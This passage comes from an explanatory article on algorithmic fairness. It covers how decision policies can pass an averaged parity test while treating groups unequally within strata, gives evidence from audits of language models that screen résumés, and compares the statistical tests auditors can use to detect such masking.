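All four sets of applicants are the same size, so averaged parity requires the university to admit equal numbers from the two groups, 50 from each. The best 50 places to give each group are in the strong department. The university therefore admits half of each group's applicants to that department and nobody to the weak one, which treats the groups equally. Ninety-one of the 100 students graduate. Any other policy that passes the averaged test must admit someone to the weak department and lose about 0.8 of a graduate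 for each place moved.

Equal treatment would still be the only optimum if the figures changed slightly, for example if the strong department's rates were 91% and 88%, the weak department's were 12% and 9%, and the groups' shares were 51% and 49%. The counterexample therefore belongs to a region of similar counterexamples with positive volume, and a result that holds "almost surely" cannot have exceptions throughout such a region.

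A companion theorem in the same paper does hold. It states that an optimiser with no fairness constraint will almost never satisfy either parity within strata or averaged parity. The unconstrained policy considers each group in each stratum separately, so the last few places go to one group in one stratum, and the other group's rate there is either zero or 100%. That leaves a gap between the two groups' rates in that stratum, and the gaps across all strata would average to zero only by coincidence.

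### The correct condition

Duality, a standard method for checking whether a solution to a linear program is optimal, gives the exact condition under which masking increases the reward. It assigns a number, called a multiplier, to each equation. Let w be the multiplier for places, which is the reward that one more place would bring, and let m be the multiplier for raising the averaged gap. The policy under test determines the values of the multipliers.

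Raising group 1's rate in stratum x by a small amount brings in reward, uses up places and raises the averaged gap. Raising group 0's rate brings in reward, uses up places and lowers the averaged gap. For each unit of the stratum's share Pr(x), the net values of the two changes are:

Group 1: Pr(1 | x) × [r(x,1) − w] − m

Group 0: Pr(0 | x) × [r(x,0) − w] + m

A policy is optimal exactly when some pair of Lagrange multipliers makes the net value zero wherever the rate is strictly between 0 and 1, zero or negative where the rate is 0, and zero or positive where it is 1. If the net value weren't zero at a rate between 0 and 1, a small change in that rate would improve the policy.

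The equal-treatment policy fills the strata in order and usually runs out of places partway through one of them, the marginal stratum i. Both groups' rates there lie between 0 and 1, so both net values are zero. Adding them cancels m and leaves:

w = Pr(1 | i) × r(i,1) + Pr(0 | i) × r(i,0)

The price of a place is therefore the average reward in the marginal stratum. It follows that r(i,1) − w equals Pr(0 | i) × [r(i,1) − r(i,0)]. Setting group 1's net value to zero then gives:

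m = Pr(1 | i) × Pr(0 | i) × [r(i,1) − r(i,0)]

With both prices known, only the other strata remain to be checked. Equal treatment is optimal under averaged parity if and only if every stratum x that it rejects satisfies both of these inequalities:

Pr(1 | x) × [r(x,1) − w] ≤ m

Pr(0 | x) × [r(x,0) − w] ≤ −m

Every stratum that the policy accepts in full must satisfy both inequalities with ≥ in place of ≤. If all the inequalities are strict, equal treatment is the only optimum, and small changes to the shares and rewards don't alter that. In the rare case where the places run out exactly at the end of a stratum, no marginal stratum determines the Lagrange multipliers, and equal treatment is optimal if at least one pair of multipliers satisfies all the inequalities.

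In the two-department example, the large department is marginal. Both groups have the same reward there, so w is 0.5 and m is 0. For group 1 in the small department, the left side of the condition is 0.2 × (1 − 0.5), or 0.1, which is greater than zero, so the condition fails and masking is advantageous. In the counterexample, the strong department is marginal, w is 0.91 and m is 0.25 × 0.02, or 0.005. For both groups in the weak department, the left side is 0.5 × (0.10 − 0.91), or about −0.4. This is far below both 0.005 and −0.005, so equal treatment is optimal.

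The useful part of the original argument also holds under this condition. Rearranged, the first inequality fails for a rejected stratum exactly when the swap return R exceeds w, and the second inequality corresponds to the opposite swap. When places are so scarce that equal treatment uses only part of the best stratum, the lower bound by Yang and colleagues is therefore positive exactly when masking is advantageous.

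### When masking pays

The decision-maker benefits from masking when it gains more from a gap between groups in one stratum than it loses from the opposite gap needed to balance it. This usually means that one group yields an unusually high reward in a stratum the decision-maker would reject under equal treatment, because the other group lowers the stratum's average. It can also mean that one group yields an unusually low reward in a stratum the decision-maker would accept under equal treatment.

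An optimiser gains nothing from masking if the reward depends only on the stratum. Both groups then bring the same reward in the marginal stratum, so m is zero, and no group in a rejected stratum is worth more than w. For example, if a lender's income bands captured everything that group membership reveals about repayment, the optimiser would gain nothing from treating the groups differently within a band. The incentive to mask arises when the strata leave out something that group membership reveals about the reward.

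Masking also brings no gain if the reward depends only on the group, however unevenly the groups are spread over the strata. If group 1 brings the higher reward everywhere, the equal-treatment policy already favours the strata where group 1 is most common, and the inequalities hold for every possible set of shares. Group composition alone is therefore not enough to produce a gain, although it is one of the two cases in which, according to the theorem, a gain occurs almost surely. The return R generally differs from w here, as stated in the proof, but it is never larger.

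The condition is simpler when the two groups have the same distribution over the strata. Equal treatment is then optimal if each group's reward is no higher in any rejected stratum than in the marginal one, and no lower in any accepted stratum. Masking increases the total reward when some strata have a higher reward than the marginal one for one group but not for the other. In the counterexample, both groups have a higher reward in the strong department, so masking doesn't increase the total.

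Suppose that in a random world the groups have identical distributions over strata of equal size, the rewards are independent random numbers, and the selection rate is 25%. With two strata, the groups prefer the same one half the time, so masking yields more reward than equal treatment in half of the worlds. With ten strata, selecting 25% of each group fills two strata and half of a third. Equal treatment is then optimal only if both groups have the same top two strata, in either order, and the same third, which happens in one of 360 worlds. So "almost surely" is wrong, but masking yields more reward in nearly all such worlds when there are many strata.

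Real rewards are unlikely to be independent between the two groups. A department with good teaching and adequate funding will probably have high graduation rates in both groups, and a borrower's income predicts repayment for men as well as women. The more closely the two groups' rewards rise and fall together across strata, the less there is to gain from masking. The 100,000 simulated worlds did not have this correlation built in, so they probably overstate how often an optimiser would choose a masked policy in practice.

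Differences in composition can make masking advantageous even when both groups agree. Suppose physics and biology each have 1,000 applicants and the university has 140 places.

| Department | Group | Applicants | Would graduate | Admitted under equal treatment | Admitted under masked policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physics | 0 | 900 | 50% | 126 | 90 |
| Physics | 1 | 100 | 90% | 14 | 0 |
| Biology | 0 | 500 | 20% | 0 | 0 |
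| Biology | 1 | 500 | 80% | 0 | 50 |

Both groups have higher graduation rates in physics, where the average is 54%, than in biology, where it is 50%. Equal treatment gives physics all the places and produces about 76 graduates. The best policy under averaged parity admits 10% of group 0 in physics and 10% of group 1 in biology, and produces 85 graduates. The gaps between the groups' admission rates are −10 and +10 points, and they cancel in the average because the departments are the same size.

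The masked policy rejects all 100 of the group-1 physics applicants, who are the most likely of all applicants to graduate. Because there are so few of them, admitting one raises group 1's physics rate by a percentage point. To balance that, the university must admit nine group-0 physics students, half of whom will not graduate. Admitting a group-1 biology student raises group 1's biology rate by a fifth of a point, which takes 1.8 group-0 physics students to balance. The university therefore prefers group-1 biology applicants, who have an 80% chance of graduating, to group-1 physics applicants, who have a 90% chance.

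### Why no intent is needed

Computer scientists call this cherry-picking, which *Cherry on the Cake* (Favier and Calders, 2024) defines as selecting someone while rejecting a better candidate from the same group. In the paper's example, a university's admitted women succeed more often than its admitted men, and the university must equalise the two success rates. It could lower its admission threshold for women and admit many additional capable students. Or it could admit a few women who are sure to drop out, which equalises the rates using far fewer places.

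Favier and Calders prove that for a wide range of fairness constraints, the best-performing model may have to cherry-pick. A developer could therefore end up with such a model without realising it, although most writers on fairness treat cherry-picking as something only a malicious designer would do. They also point out that under a simple and common measure of performance, neither raw parity nor parity within strata requires cherry-picking. The physics and biology example shows that averaged parity can require it, even though averaged parity looks like a compromise between the other two.

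A masked policy needn't involve cherry-picking. In the two-department example, the university takes the best applicants available from each group, and the unfairness is entirely between groups. Both kinds of policy can arise without anyone choosing them. If a developer specifies a reward, a number of places and a zero averaged gap, and the condition for equal treatment doesn't hold, any optimiser that finds the best policy will find a masked one, even if the developer never looks at the rates within strata.

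The best policy under a constraint also depends on the population and the objective, so changing the learning method doesn't remove the problem. *Fairness vs Performance* (Wilms and Heitz, 2026) examines fairness scores that compare group averages, including the gap in overall selection rates. It proves that the best trade-offs between fairness and performance always use a separate cut-off for each group, applied to each person's estimated chance of success. Two people with the same estimated chance can then get different decisions because they belong to different groups.

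Wilms and Heitz compared this theoretical optimum with a model trained on US census records to predict high incomes. The training algorithm, by Suyun Liu and Luis Nunes Vicente, searches for good trade-offs between accuracy and equal selection rates. When accuracy was the only goal, the model's cut-off was about the same for both groups. When the algorithm also had to narrow the gap in selection rates, the cut-offs moved apart, although the model could only infer the protected attribute from other features. Wilms and Heitz describe this as an anecdotal observation that they expect to generalise. The experiment shows that an ordinary training procedure can learn to treat groups differently without being instructed to. Their theorem does not cover an average of gaps within strata, so it supports the point about masked policies only indirectly.

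The linear program takes the rewards as known, but a real system has to estimate them, sometimes from very few people. The small department in the first example has only 20 applicants from group 1, and a graduation rate estimated from so few could easily be 10 or 20 percentage points off. If two strata have similar true rewards, such errors can make the better stratum appear to differ between groups. The optimiser may then select a masked policy that treats applicants unequally because of noise and brings no real gain.

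## What other unfair policies pass a parity test, and have they been seen in practice?

Computer scientists had described unfair policies that pass a parity test years before anyone wrote masking as a linear program. Most of their examples concern raw parity, and several are masked policies with a different choice of stratum. It is harder to establish whether such policies occur in practice, because an audit may find unequal subgroups behind an acceptable total without showing that a parity target caused them. Even an experiment that shows the target caused them may not show that anyone meant to deceive an auditor.

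### Equal numbers, badly chosen

Raw parity fixes how many people a decision-maker selects from each group, but not which ones. *Fairness Through Awareness* (Dwork, Hardt and colleagues, 2011) gives three examples of this. In one, the most talented members of a minority go into science and engineering and the less talented into finance, while the majority does the reverse. An employer that knows only the majority's habits looks for talent among economics graduates. It can hire from both groups at the same rate but end up with the minority's weaker candidates. The employer means no harm, but makes this mistake because it ignores group membership, as a policy of blindness to race or sex requires.

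Another employer selects unqualified members of the minority so that their poor results will justify rejecting the group later. Dwork and colleagues call this a self-fulfilling prophecy. A less malicious employer could produce the same poor results by choosing minority candidates at random and other candidates carefully.

In the third example, a firm shows an advertisement to members of the minority who probably want the product and to members of the majority who almost certainly don't. Both groups see the advertisement equally often, but most of the people who click on it belong to the minority.

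The second and third examples can be masked policies. Suppose that 100 people from each group apply for a job and half of each group are qualified. The employer hires the 50 qualified applicants from the majority and the 50 unqualified ones from the minority, so each group has a selection rate of 50%. If the auditor stratifies by qualification, the minority's selection rate is 100 percentage points lower than the majority's among qualified applicants and 100 points higher among unqualified ones, so the average gap is zero. Comparing the groups within each stratum exposes the policy if the auditor has a trustworthy record of who was qualified. The economics example is harder to catch because an employer that hires every economics graduate and nobody else treats the groups identically within each field of study. The inequality appears only when the auditor stratifies by talent.

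A policy can also pass a parity test for a group while excluding part of that group entirely. Dwork and colleagues imagine a firm that wants no customers with AIDS, the late stage of HIV infection, but must treat people with and without HIV equally. Suppose that 5% of people with HIV have AIDS. The firm's advertising system puts everyone with AIDS in one category, along with 5% of the people without HIV, and the firm refuses everyone in that category. This satisfies parity because the firm refuses 5% of each group, but it also turns away every person with AIDS.

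### Fairness gerrymandering

Kearns, Neel and colleagues (2018), in *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering*, consider people who belong to two protected groups at once. In their example, there are equal numbers of black men, black women, white men and white women, and a rule approves only black men and white women.

| | Men approved | Women approved | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 100% | 0% | 50% |
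| White | 0% | 100% | 50% |
| Both | 50% | 50% | 50% |

The rule approves half of each race and half of each sex, so an auditor who checks race and then sex finds perfect parity both times. The arithmetic is the same as in a masked policy, with sex in place of department. The approval rate for black men is 100 percentage points above that for white men, the rate for black women is 100 points below that for white women, and the two gaps average to zero.

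Adding an ordinary stratum, such as qualification, does not necessarily expose the rule. If qualified people are equally common in all four combinations, the rule also approves half of the qualified people of each race and half of the qualified people of each sex. It therefore satisfies parity within strata for race alone and for sex alone. The auditor has to compare the combinations directly, and their number grows quickly as attributes are added. Ten yes-or-no attributes produce 1,024 combinations, so a full search takes a lot of work.

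Kearns and colleagues report that the problem is "not merely hypothetical". When they applied standard machine learning methods to real data, similar violations appeared in subgroups of the protected groups. They then trained models on the Communities and Crime dataset, treating 18 of its attributes as protected. Their method roughly equalised false positive rates (how often a model wrongly predicts the outcome for people who do not have it) across every subgroup that a weighted sum of the 18 attributes could define, and the models still made useful predictions. Ordinary training therefore produced disparities between subgroups, and a developer who looked for them could reduce them.

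An auditor has to fix the class of subgroups before seeing the decisions. Otherwise, the auditor could define a subgroup as the people a model misclassified, and call any imperfect model unfair to them.

### Language models that score résumés

Much of the recent evidence on combinations of race and sex comes from audits of language models used to screen job applicants. Researchers give a model invented résumés with names that signal race and sex, then compare the results. In *Measuring Gender and Racial Biases in Large Language Models* (2024), An, Huang and colleagues had OpenAI's GPT-3.5 score about 361,000 résumés from 0 to 100. They drew work experience, education and skills at random from realistic distributions, so the groups were equally qualified on average.

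Black candidates scored 0.074 points lower than white candidates overall, a difference that was not significant at the usual 5% level. The combinations looked quite different:

| Candidates | Score relative to white men |
|---|---|
| White women | +0.223 |
| Black women | +0.379 |
| Black men | −0.303 |

Black men scored 0.303 points below white men, while black women scored 0.156 points above white women. Those two gaps average −0.074, the overall gap for race. This is a mild case of the pattern that Kearns and colleagues described, and it arose without anyone designing it. A comparison by sex would still have revealed a disparity, because women scored 0.452 points higher than men.

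The gaps cancel less completely when scores are turned into decisions. If an employer accepted everyone who scored at least 80, about 35% of the candidates would pass. Black women would be 1.7 percentage points more likely to pass than white men, white women 1.4 points more likely, and black men 1.4 points less likely. The race gap is 1.4 points against black men and only 0.3 points in favour of black women, so combining men and women cancels only a small part of it. The effects are modest. With groups of equal size, black men would pass at roughly nine tenths of the rate of black women, which is above the 80% threshold that US courts look at.

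An and colleagues' published version in *PNAS Nexus* extended the test to GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3-70b. According to VoxDev's *AI hiring tools exhibit complex gender and racial biases* (2025), all five models gave women higher scores, and most gave black men lower scores than equally qualified white men.

Other audits of that period also found harm to black men, but acceptable aggregate results did not always hide it. Wilson and Caliskan (2024), in *Gender, Race, and Intersectional Bias in Resume Screening via Language Model Retrieval*, tested models that match résumés to job descriptions in nine occupations. White-sounding names had a significant advantage in 85.1% of cases, and women's names in only 11.1%. Black men were at a disadvantage in up to 100% of cases, but these models would already have failed a simple comparison by race. *Fairness Is Not Enough*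 (2025) reports one model that penalised only black men when scoring candidates for a human resources job. That result was exploratory and significant only before correction for the number of comparisons.

The broadest recent test points the other way. *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability* (Wang, Shen and Thaler, 2026) examined hiring decisions by 29 models across 177 occupations. Models that had gone through post-training, the stage that adapts a model to human instructions and preferences, selected women 13% more often than otherwise identical men. They selected black candidates 8% more often than white candidates, and disabled candidates 6% less often than candidates without a disability. The study found no significant combined effect for any pair of these characteristics beyond their separate effects. On these figures, a black woman's advantage over a white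 man is the two advantages multiplied, about 22%, so an auditor who looked only at the totals for each characteristic would miss very little.

This result weakens the case that language models generally treat combinations of race and sex in opposite ways. It does not rule out the pattern in a particular model, because Wang and colleagues pooled the models for this test. Opposite effects in two models could cancel out, just as opposite gaps in two departments can.

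Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona (2026), in *Monocultural Biases*, looked at applicants whom nearly every model rejects. They gave ten models pairs of candidates for 76 occupations and varied one candidate's race, sex and age. They counted a candidate as systemically excluded if at least nine of the ten models chose that candidate less than half the time. Among post-trained models, the exclusion rate ranged from 12.2% to 21.7% across the eight combinations of race, sex and age. Age accounted for most of the spread, with average rates of 20.1% for older candidates and 14.5% for younger ones. An audit limited to race and sex would have missed the main problem, which a comparison by age would have found.

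A total can also be close to zero because a model favours black candidates in some cases and white candidates in others. Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, gave 14 models 24,024 pairs of applications that were identical except that one had a black-associated name and the other a white-associated name. GPT-3.5, the only model from 2023, called back white candidates 2.12 percentage points more often. Every later model either favoured black candidates, by up to 3.01 points, or showed no significant gap.

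Four of the later models had no significant race gap, but every later model made different decisions within at least 547 pairs, or 2.3% of the total. In those four models, the differences nearly cancelled out. Changing a candidate's outcome because of a name is arbitrary treatment of individuals, but it is weak evidence of unequal subgroups. Each pair differed in the particular names as well as in race, and swapping one white-associated name for another might also have changed some decisions.

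The audit closest to masking in the strict sense varied the job advertisement instead of the candidate. Kitahara and Yamaguchi (2026), in *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs*, wrote two versions of each of 20 job advertisements, one in inclusive language and one with phrases such as "seamless cultural fit" that can signal exclusion. Six small models then played job seekers of different races and rated their interest from 1 to 10.

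| Wording | White | Black | Gap (black minus white) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inclusive | 8.11 | 8.48 | +0.37 |
| Coded exclusion | 7.42 | 6.88 | −0.54 |

Averaged over the two wordings, the gap is less than a tenth of a point. The same models, acting as recruiters, rated women 0.13 points below men for jobs advertised in competitive, dominant language and 0.42 points above them for jobs advertised in cooperative language. These opposite gaps occur in different kinds of job, much as those in the admissions example occurred in different departments. But Kitahara and Yamaguchi tested how each group's ratings changed with the wording, not whether the gap between groups reversed, and the smaller gaps could be due to chance. In addition, the race figures describe interest in a job, which comes before any selection.

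None of these audits shows that a parity target produced the inequality. Wang and colleagues come nearest to identifying a cause. They compared ten pairs of models before and after post-training and found that post-training made the advantages for women and black candidates about five times as large. But post-training has many goals, and equal hiring rates are not known to have been one of them.

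### Unequal treatment without seeing the group

An experimenter has to train the same model with and without a parity target to show that the target causes inequality. Lipton, Chouldechova and McAuley (2018), in *Does mitigating ML's impact disparity require treatment disparity?*, did this for a popular family of methods. These methods use the protected attribute during training to bring groups' selection rates closer together, but the finished model does not receive it as an input. Developers adopt them because a model without access to an applicant's sex appears unable to discriminate by sex.

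That appearance is misleading when other features carry the same information. If the permitted features fully reveal the protected attribute, a model can infer it and apply any rule that uses it, including a masked policy. A partial proxy is less powerful but can still be enough, as the two-department university shows.

Suppose the university is not allowed to use an applicant's group but knows each applicant's postcode. The postcode indicates the right group for 90% of the people in each group and has no other connection with graduation. The university divides its 30 places between two pools and draws at random from each. On average, 12.3 places go to large-department applicants whose postcodes indicate group 0, and 17.7 go to small-department applicants whose postcodes indicate group 1.

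| Department | Group 0 admitted | Group 1 admitted | Gap (group 1 minus group 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large | 31% | 3% | −27 points |
| Small | 7% | 61% | +55 points |

The large department has twice as many applicants as the small one, so the averaged gap is zero. About 19.8 of the 30 students graduate, compared with 15 under equal treatment and 25 under the masked policy that uses the group directly. Using the postcode instead of the group therefore achieves nearly half of the gain from masking. The university needs data on applicants' groups to work out how to divide the places, but not to decide on any individual.

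Proxies can also create unfairness inside a group. Lipton and colleagues simulated past hiring decisions based only on work experience. Men averaged 11 years of experience and women five, and women had longer hair. A model trained on experience and hair length reproduced the past decisions with 96% accuracy, but it hired women at 26% of the rate for men. They retrained it with a method by Zafar and colleagues that narrows the gap between the two rates. The women's rate rose to 105% of the men's, and accuracy fell to 74%.

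The new model achieved parity by rewarding long hair. It rejected several short-haired women with at least 12 years of experience and hired several long-haired men whose experience would not have been enough before. An auditor who compared men and women with the same experience would correctly find that the model favours women, since long hair helps and women tend to have longer hair. But the auditor would not see that the correction had led the model to reject some of the best-qualified women. Comparisons between groups, whether in total or within strata, cannot show which members of a group were made worse off to achieve its average.

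### Training for parity on real data

*Does mitigating ML's impact disparity require treatment disparity?* repeats the experiment with about 9,000 real applicants to a master's programme in computer science at a large US university. Faculty reviewers had judged which applicants were above the bar and had admitted men and women at nearly equal rates, so Lipton and colleagues added bias by relabelling a quarter of the admitted women as rejected. They trained two models on the altered records, one without a parity target and one with the method by Zafar and colleagues, and compared them on the held-out half of the applicants.

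The other features only weakly predicted an applicant's sex. A model built to tell men from women using those features would have ranked a random man and woman correctly 59% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Even so, the parity method rejected 43 applicants who would otherwise have been admitted, including five women whose records resembled men's. Many of the applicants who benefited were men whose records resembled women's.

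The two models differed only in the parity target, so the experiment shows that the target caused the model to reject five women it would otherwise have admitted. Five is a small number out of some 4,500 test applicants, however, and the bias in the records was artificial.

The method also did poorly at achieving parity. At most, it raised women's admission rate from 71.4% of the men's to 77.6%. Using a separate cut-off for each sex raised the ratio to almost 100%, with accuracy less than one percentage point below that of the parity method. Separate cut-offs also preserve the order of applicants within each sex, so no woman loses her place to a woman with a lower predicted chance of success. However, this rule uses sex openly.

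Lipton and colleagues found similar results in five public datasets on income, marketing, credit, staff turnover and customer turnover, with sex or marital status as the protected attribute. At the same accuracy as the parity-trained model, separate cut-offs brought the ratio of selection rates to within half a percentage point of 100% in four of the five datasets. Parity training didn't come that close in any of them, although it reached 102% in the marketing data. In the income data, it slightly worsened the ratio, from 31% to 29%. These comparisons show how inefficient parity training is but don't measure how many people in the protected group it harmed, so the direct evidence of harm comes from the admissions experiment.

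This result and the experiment by Wilms and Heitz, in which training for equal selection rates pushed two groups' cut-offs apart, are good laboratory evidence that optimising for a total can cause unequal treatment. Both experiments targeted raw parity and used stored records, so they do not show how often a deployed system behaves this way, or whether training for averaged parity produces masked policies outside a simulation.

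*Algorithmic Fairness from a Non-ideal Perspective* (2020) notes that a parity-trained admissions model of this kind favours subfields that more women have chosen in the past, such as human-computer interaction, over male-dominated ones such as machine learning. A woman applying to study machine learning would then do worse because few women had applied before her. The paper warns that, as people respond to these incentives, the method could amplify the injustice it was meant to correct.

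### Deliberate gaming

The evidence that anyone games a parity test on purpose is much thinner. Dwork and colleagues report one real-world example. Auditors check that certain firms interview enough minority candidates, and the firms apparently take less care to invite the strongest ones. The interview figures look fair, but minority candidates' chances of being hired do not improve much. The source is a private communication, with no firms named and no numbers given. Even if the account is accurate, carelessness would explain the firms' behavior just as well as deliberate deception would.

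The reasons to expect gaming are clearer than the evidence that it has happened. Lipton and colleagues point out that parity training without the protected attribute works better when the other features reveal more about it. This gives a developer an incentive to improve the model's results under the parity target by adding features that predict sex but have no bearing on the job. The developer could defend each new feature as ordinary data, and the model would still have no input labelled "sex".

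Dwork and colleagues also describe a tactic for defeating individual complaints, which they call reverse tokenism. A bank accused of rejecting someone because of race points to a better-qualified applicant from the majority whom it also rejected. By deliberately rejecting one good customer, the bank can answer every such complaint. Dwork and colleagues imagined this defense and did not observe a bank using it.

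Researchers have shown that a dishonest developer could deceive auditors who use a different kind of test, in which software estimates how much each feature contributed to a model's decision. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (Popoola and Sheppard, 2026) reviews several studies in which researchers made two common tools of this kind, SHAP and LIME, produce innocent explanations for discriminatory models. Those researchers built the deception themselves to test the tools, so the studies don't show how many developers have tried it.

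## Can an auditor detect this from the decisions alone?

An outside auditor often has only a record of decisions listing each person's group, stratum and outcome. An averaged test can't expose a masked policy, because the averaged gap is zero. The auditor has to test the strata, which usually takes more decisions. Yang and colleagues go further, calling masking "essentially impossible to detect or regulate" from decision statistics, and want regulators to examine the model instead. Their own example of a two-department university shows that this is too pessimistic when the auditor knows the strata.

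### Testing the average and testing every stratum

To test averaged parity, an auditor divides the averaged gap by its standard error, which measures how much the gap would vary by chance. If the result is above 1.96 or below −1.96, the auditor rejects the hypothesis that the averaged gap is zero. A system with no averaged gap would fail this z-test about 5% of the time, and so would a masked policy.

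To test parity within strata, an auditor first tests each stratum separately. Fisher's exact test suits small strata. It takes the number of people in each group and the number of places as fixed. Its p-value is the probability that a random allocation of the places would produce a result at least as unlikely as the real one.

Suppose the auditor of the two-department university sees only 30 applicants, in the same proportions as the full 300. The small department then has eight applicants from group 0, all rejected, and two from group 1, both admitted. There are 45 ways to choose two people out of ten, and only one includes both applicants from group 1. The p-value is therefore 1/45, or about 0.022.

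Holm's correction accounts for the number of tests. It compares the smallest p-value with 5% divided by the number of strata, the next smallest with 5% divided by one less than that number, and so on until a comparison fails. This keeps the chance of wrongly rejecting parity in even one stratum to at most 5%. With two departments, the first threshold is 2.5%, so the auditor can reject parity within strata after 30 decisions. A real sample of 30 would not have exactly these proportions, so the auditor might need somewhat more decisions. With all 300 applicants, the small department's p-value is below 10⁻²⁰.

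This mask is easy to detect because its gaps are so large. In the linear program, the best policy under averaged parity has a gap of either zero or 100 points in all but at most two strata. An optimiser that fully maximises reward therefore produces obvious gaps, unless the regulator also limits the gaps within strata or the optimiser has only weak proxies for the group.

The other common method adds up the evidence from all the strata. For each combination of group and outcome in a stratum, the auditor takes the difference between the observed count and the count expected if the decision were independent of the group, squares it, and divides by the expected count. The sum over all combinations and strata is the chi-squared statistic. *Conditional Independence Testing for Discrete Distributions* (Kim, Neykov and colleagues, 2023) explains that the usual threshold for this statistic comes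 from a chi-squared distribution. With two groups and two outcomes, it has one degree of freedom per stratum. Squaring removes the signs, so gaps in opposite directions add to the statistic instead of cancelling.

### Stratified tests that can still cancel

The Cochran–Mantel–Haenszel (CMH) test is a standard test for stratified data. In each stratum, it takes the number of people selected from group 1 and subtracts the number expected under independence. It then adds these differences across strata, squares the total and divides by the total's variance. Because it adds the differences before squaring, positive and negative differences can cancel.

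If a stratum has n₁ people from group 1 and n₀ from group 0, the difference for that stratum equals:

[n₁ × n₀ / (n₁ + n₀)] × (group 1's selection rate − group 0's selection rate)

CMH therefore tests an average gap using its own weights, which are largest in big strata where the groups are evenly mixed. Yang and colleagues list it among the tests for global measures of dependence, which they leave to future work.

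The tests lead to different conclusions about the six Berkeley departments:

| Test | Result | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| z-test of the averaged gap | +4.3 points for women | 0.02 |
| CMH | +1.8 points for women, with its own weights | 0.22 |
| Chi-squared sum | 19.9, with six degrees of freedom | 0.003 |
| Fisher's exact test with Holm | Only department A differs | below 0.001 for A |

An auditor relying on CMH would find no significant difference between men and women. Department A, where women's admission rate was 20 points higher, gets only 11% of the weight because few women applied there, and the opposite gaps in C and E bring the total closer to zero. The chi-squared sum shows strong evidence of unequal rates, but nearly all of it comes from department A. Without that department, the sum is 2.7 with five degrees of freedom, which is entirely compatible with chance.

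The Cochran-Mantel-Haenszel (CMH) test would catch the two-department mask, but only because the university balanced its gaps using different weights. The CMH weights for the two departments are 18 and 16, so gaps of −50 and +100 points don't cancel. The p-value for all 300 applicants is about 0.0002. A university that knew its regulator used CMH could balance the gaps using those weights instead.

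### How many decisions does each test need?

Most unfair policies have smaller gaps than the optimised ones, and smaller gaps take more data to detect. Suppose there are ten strata of equal size, each with equal numbers from the two groups. In every stratum, one group's selection rate is 60% and the other's is 40%. The auditor tests at the 5% level and wants an 80% chance (the test's power) of detecting the inequality.

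With n decisions in total, the strength of the evidence is roughly n times the square of the gap, or 0.04n. If the same group is ahead in every stratum, the averaged test needs a strength of (1.96 + 0.84)², or about 7.85. The auditor therefore needs 7.85 / 0.04 ≈ 200 decisions.

If the leading group alternates from stratum to stratum, the averaged gap is zero. The chi-squared sum can still detect the gaps, but with ten degrees of freedom it needs a strength of about 16.2. That takes about 400 decisions, or 20 people from each group in each stratum.

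Holm's correction requires more decisions. To reject parity, at least one stratum must have a p-value below 0.005. For an 80% chance that at least one of the ten strata does, each needs about a 15% chance. By the same approximation, that takes about 780 decisions. Fisher's exact test is conservative in small strata, which raises the figure to about 960.

| Test | Same group ahead everywhere | Group ahead alternates |
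|---|---|---|
| z-test of the averaged gap | 200 | No number is enough |
| Chi-squared sum | 400 | 400 |
| Approximate test per stratum, with Holm | 780 | 780 |
| Fisher's exact test per stratum, with Holm | 960 | 960 |

In this example, an auditor who drops the assumption that the gaps all have the same sign needs twice as many decisions. That is a small burden for a bank or a large university, but perhaps not for a small employer. The size of the gaps matters more than the choice of test. Halving them to ten points quadruples every number in the table, so an auditor using the chi-squared sum would need about 1,600 decisions.

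Holm's correction does better when the inequality is concentrated in a few strata. A masked policy must have gaps in at least two. If exactly two of the ten strata have 20-point gaps, the chi-squared sum needs about 2,000 decisions and the approximate tests with Holm's correction need about 2,200. Holm's correction also identifies the strata responsible, which an auditor would have to do anyway before asking a firm for an explanation.

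### A simulated parole policy

Yang and colleagues measured the delay in detection using data from COMPAS, a commercial tool that estimates how likely a defendant is to reoffend. They designed a parole policy to release at least 10% of people while minimizing the expected number who reoffended within two years. The protected attribute was minority status. They formed strata from age, prior record, seriousness of the charge, and sex, and varied the number of strata by dividing these variables more or less finely.

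One experiment compared an equal-treatment policy, a masked policy, and an undisguised policy with no fairness constraint. It applied each policy to increasingly large samples, testing both the averaged gap and the gaps within strata, until a test rejected the policy. The averaged test rejected the undisguised policy quickly, but took about as long to reject the masked policy as the equal-treatment policy. Even with both kinds of test, the masked policy lasted longer than the undisguised one, and the difference grew with the number of strata. The sum of the gaps faced by everyone judged before detection was also largest under the masked policy.

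The masked policy goes undetected for over five times as long as the undisguised one in the March 2026 version of the paper, and over twice as long in a later version. The two versions also test the strata differently. The earlier one uses Fisher's exact test in each stratum and combines the p-values with Fisher's method, which sums −2 × ln(p) over the strata. The later one uses Fisher's exact test with Holm's correction.

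Offsetting gaps in a masked policy don't invalidate the combined test, although the later version rejects it for that reason. The method requires the p-values to be independent when the null hypothesis is true, that is, when there are no gaps. Different strata contain different people, and Fisher's exact test takes the number selected in each stratum as given. If the policy treats the groups equally, who is selected in one stratum therefore carries no information about who is selected in another, even if the strata share a fixed number of places. Offsetting gaps arise only when the null hypothesis is false, so they can't cause false alarms. They also don't cancel in the sum, because a large gap in either direction gives a small two-sided p-value, and each stratum adds −2 × ln(p), which is never negative.

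A better reason to prefer Holm here is that an optimised policy with a release rate of 10% will probably release nobody in many strata. The p-value in such a stratum is always 1, which adds nothing to Fisher's sum, but the stratum still raises the threshold in the March version. If only two of 50 strata have gaps, each of 100 points, the combined test would need about 25 people from each group in both of those strata, whereas Holm would need only seven from each group in one of them. This effect may explain part of the difference between "five times" and "twice", although other parts of the simulation may also have changed. An auditor could avoid the effect by leaving out strata where everyone received the same decision.

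The simulation also tests the same policy repeatedly, each time with more data. A test with a 5% false-alarm rate will reject a fair policy if an auditor repeats it often enough, and the fair policy in the simulation did eventually fail. A regulator who reviewed a parole board every quarter would need to correct for repeated testing, which would delay detection of all three policies. Yang and colleagues warn that unfair models could go undetected "for years", but the simulation measures delay in number of decisions, and how long those take depends on the caseload.

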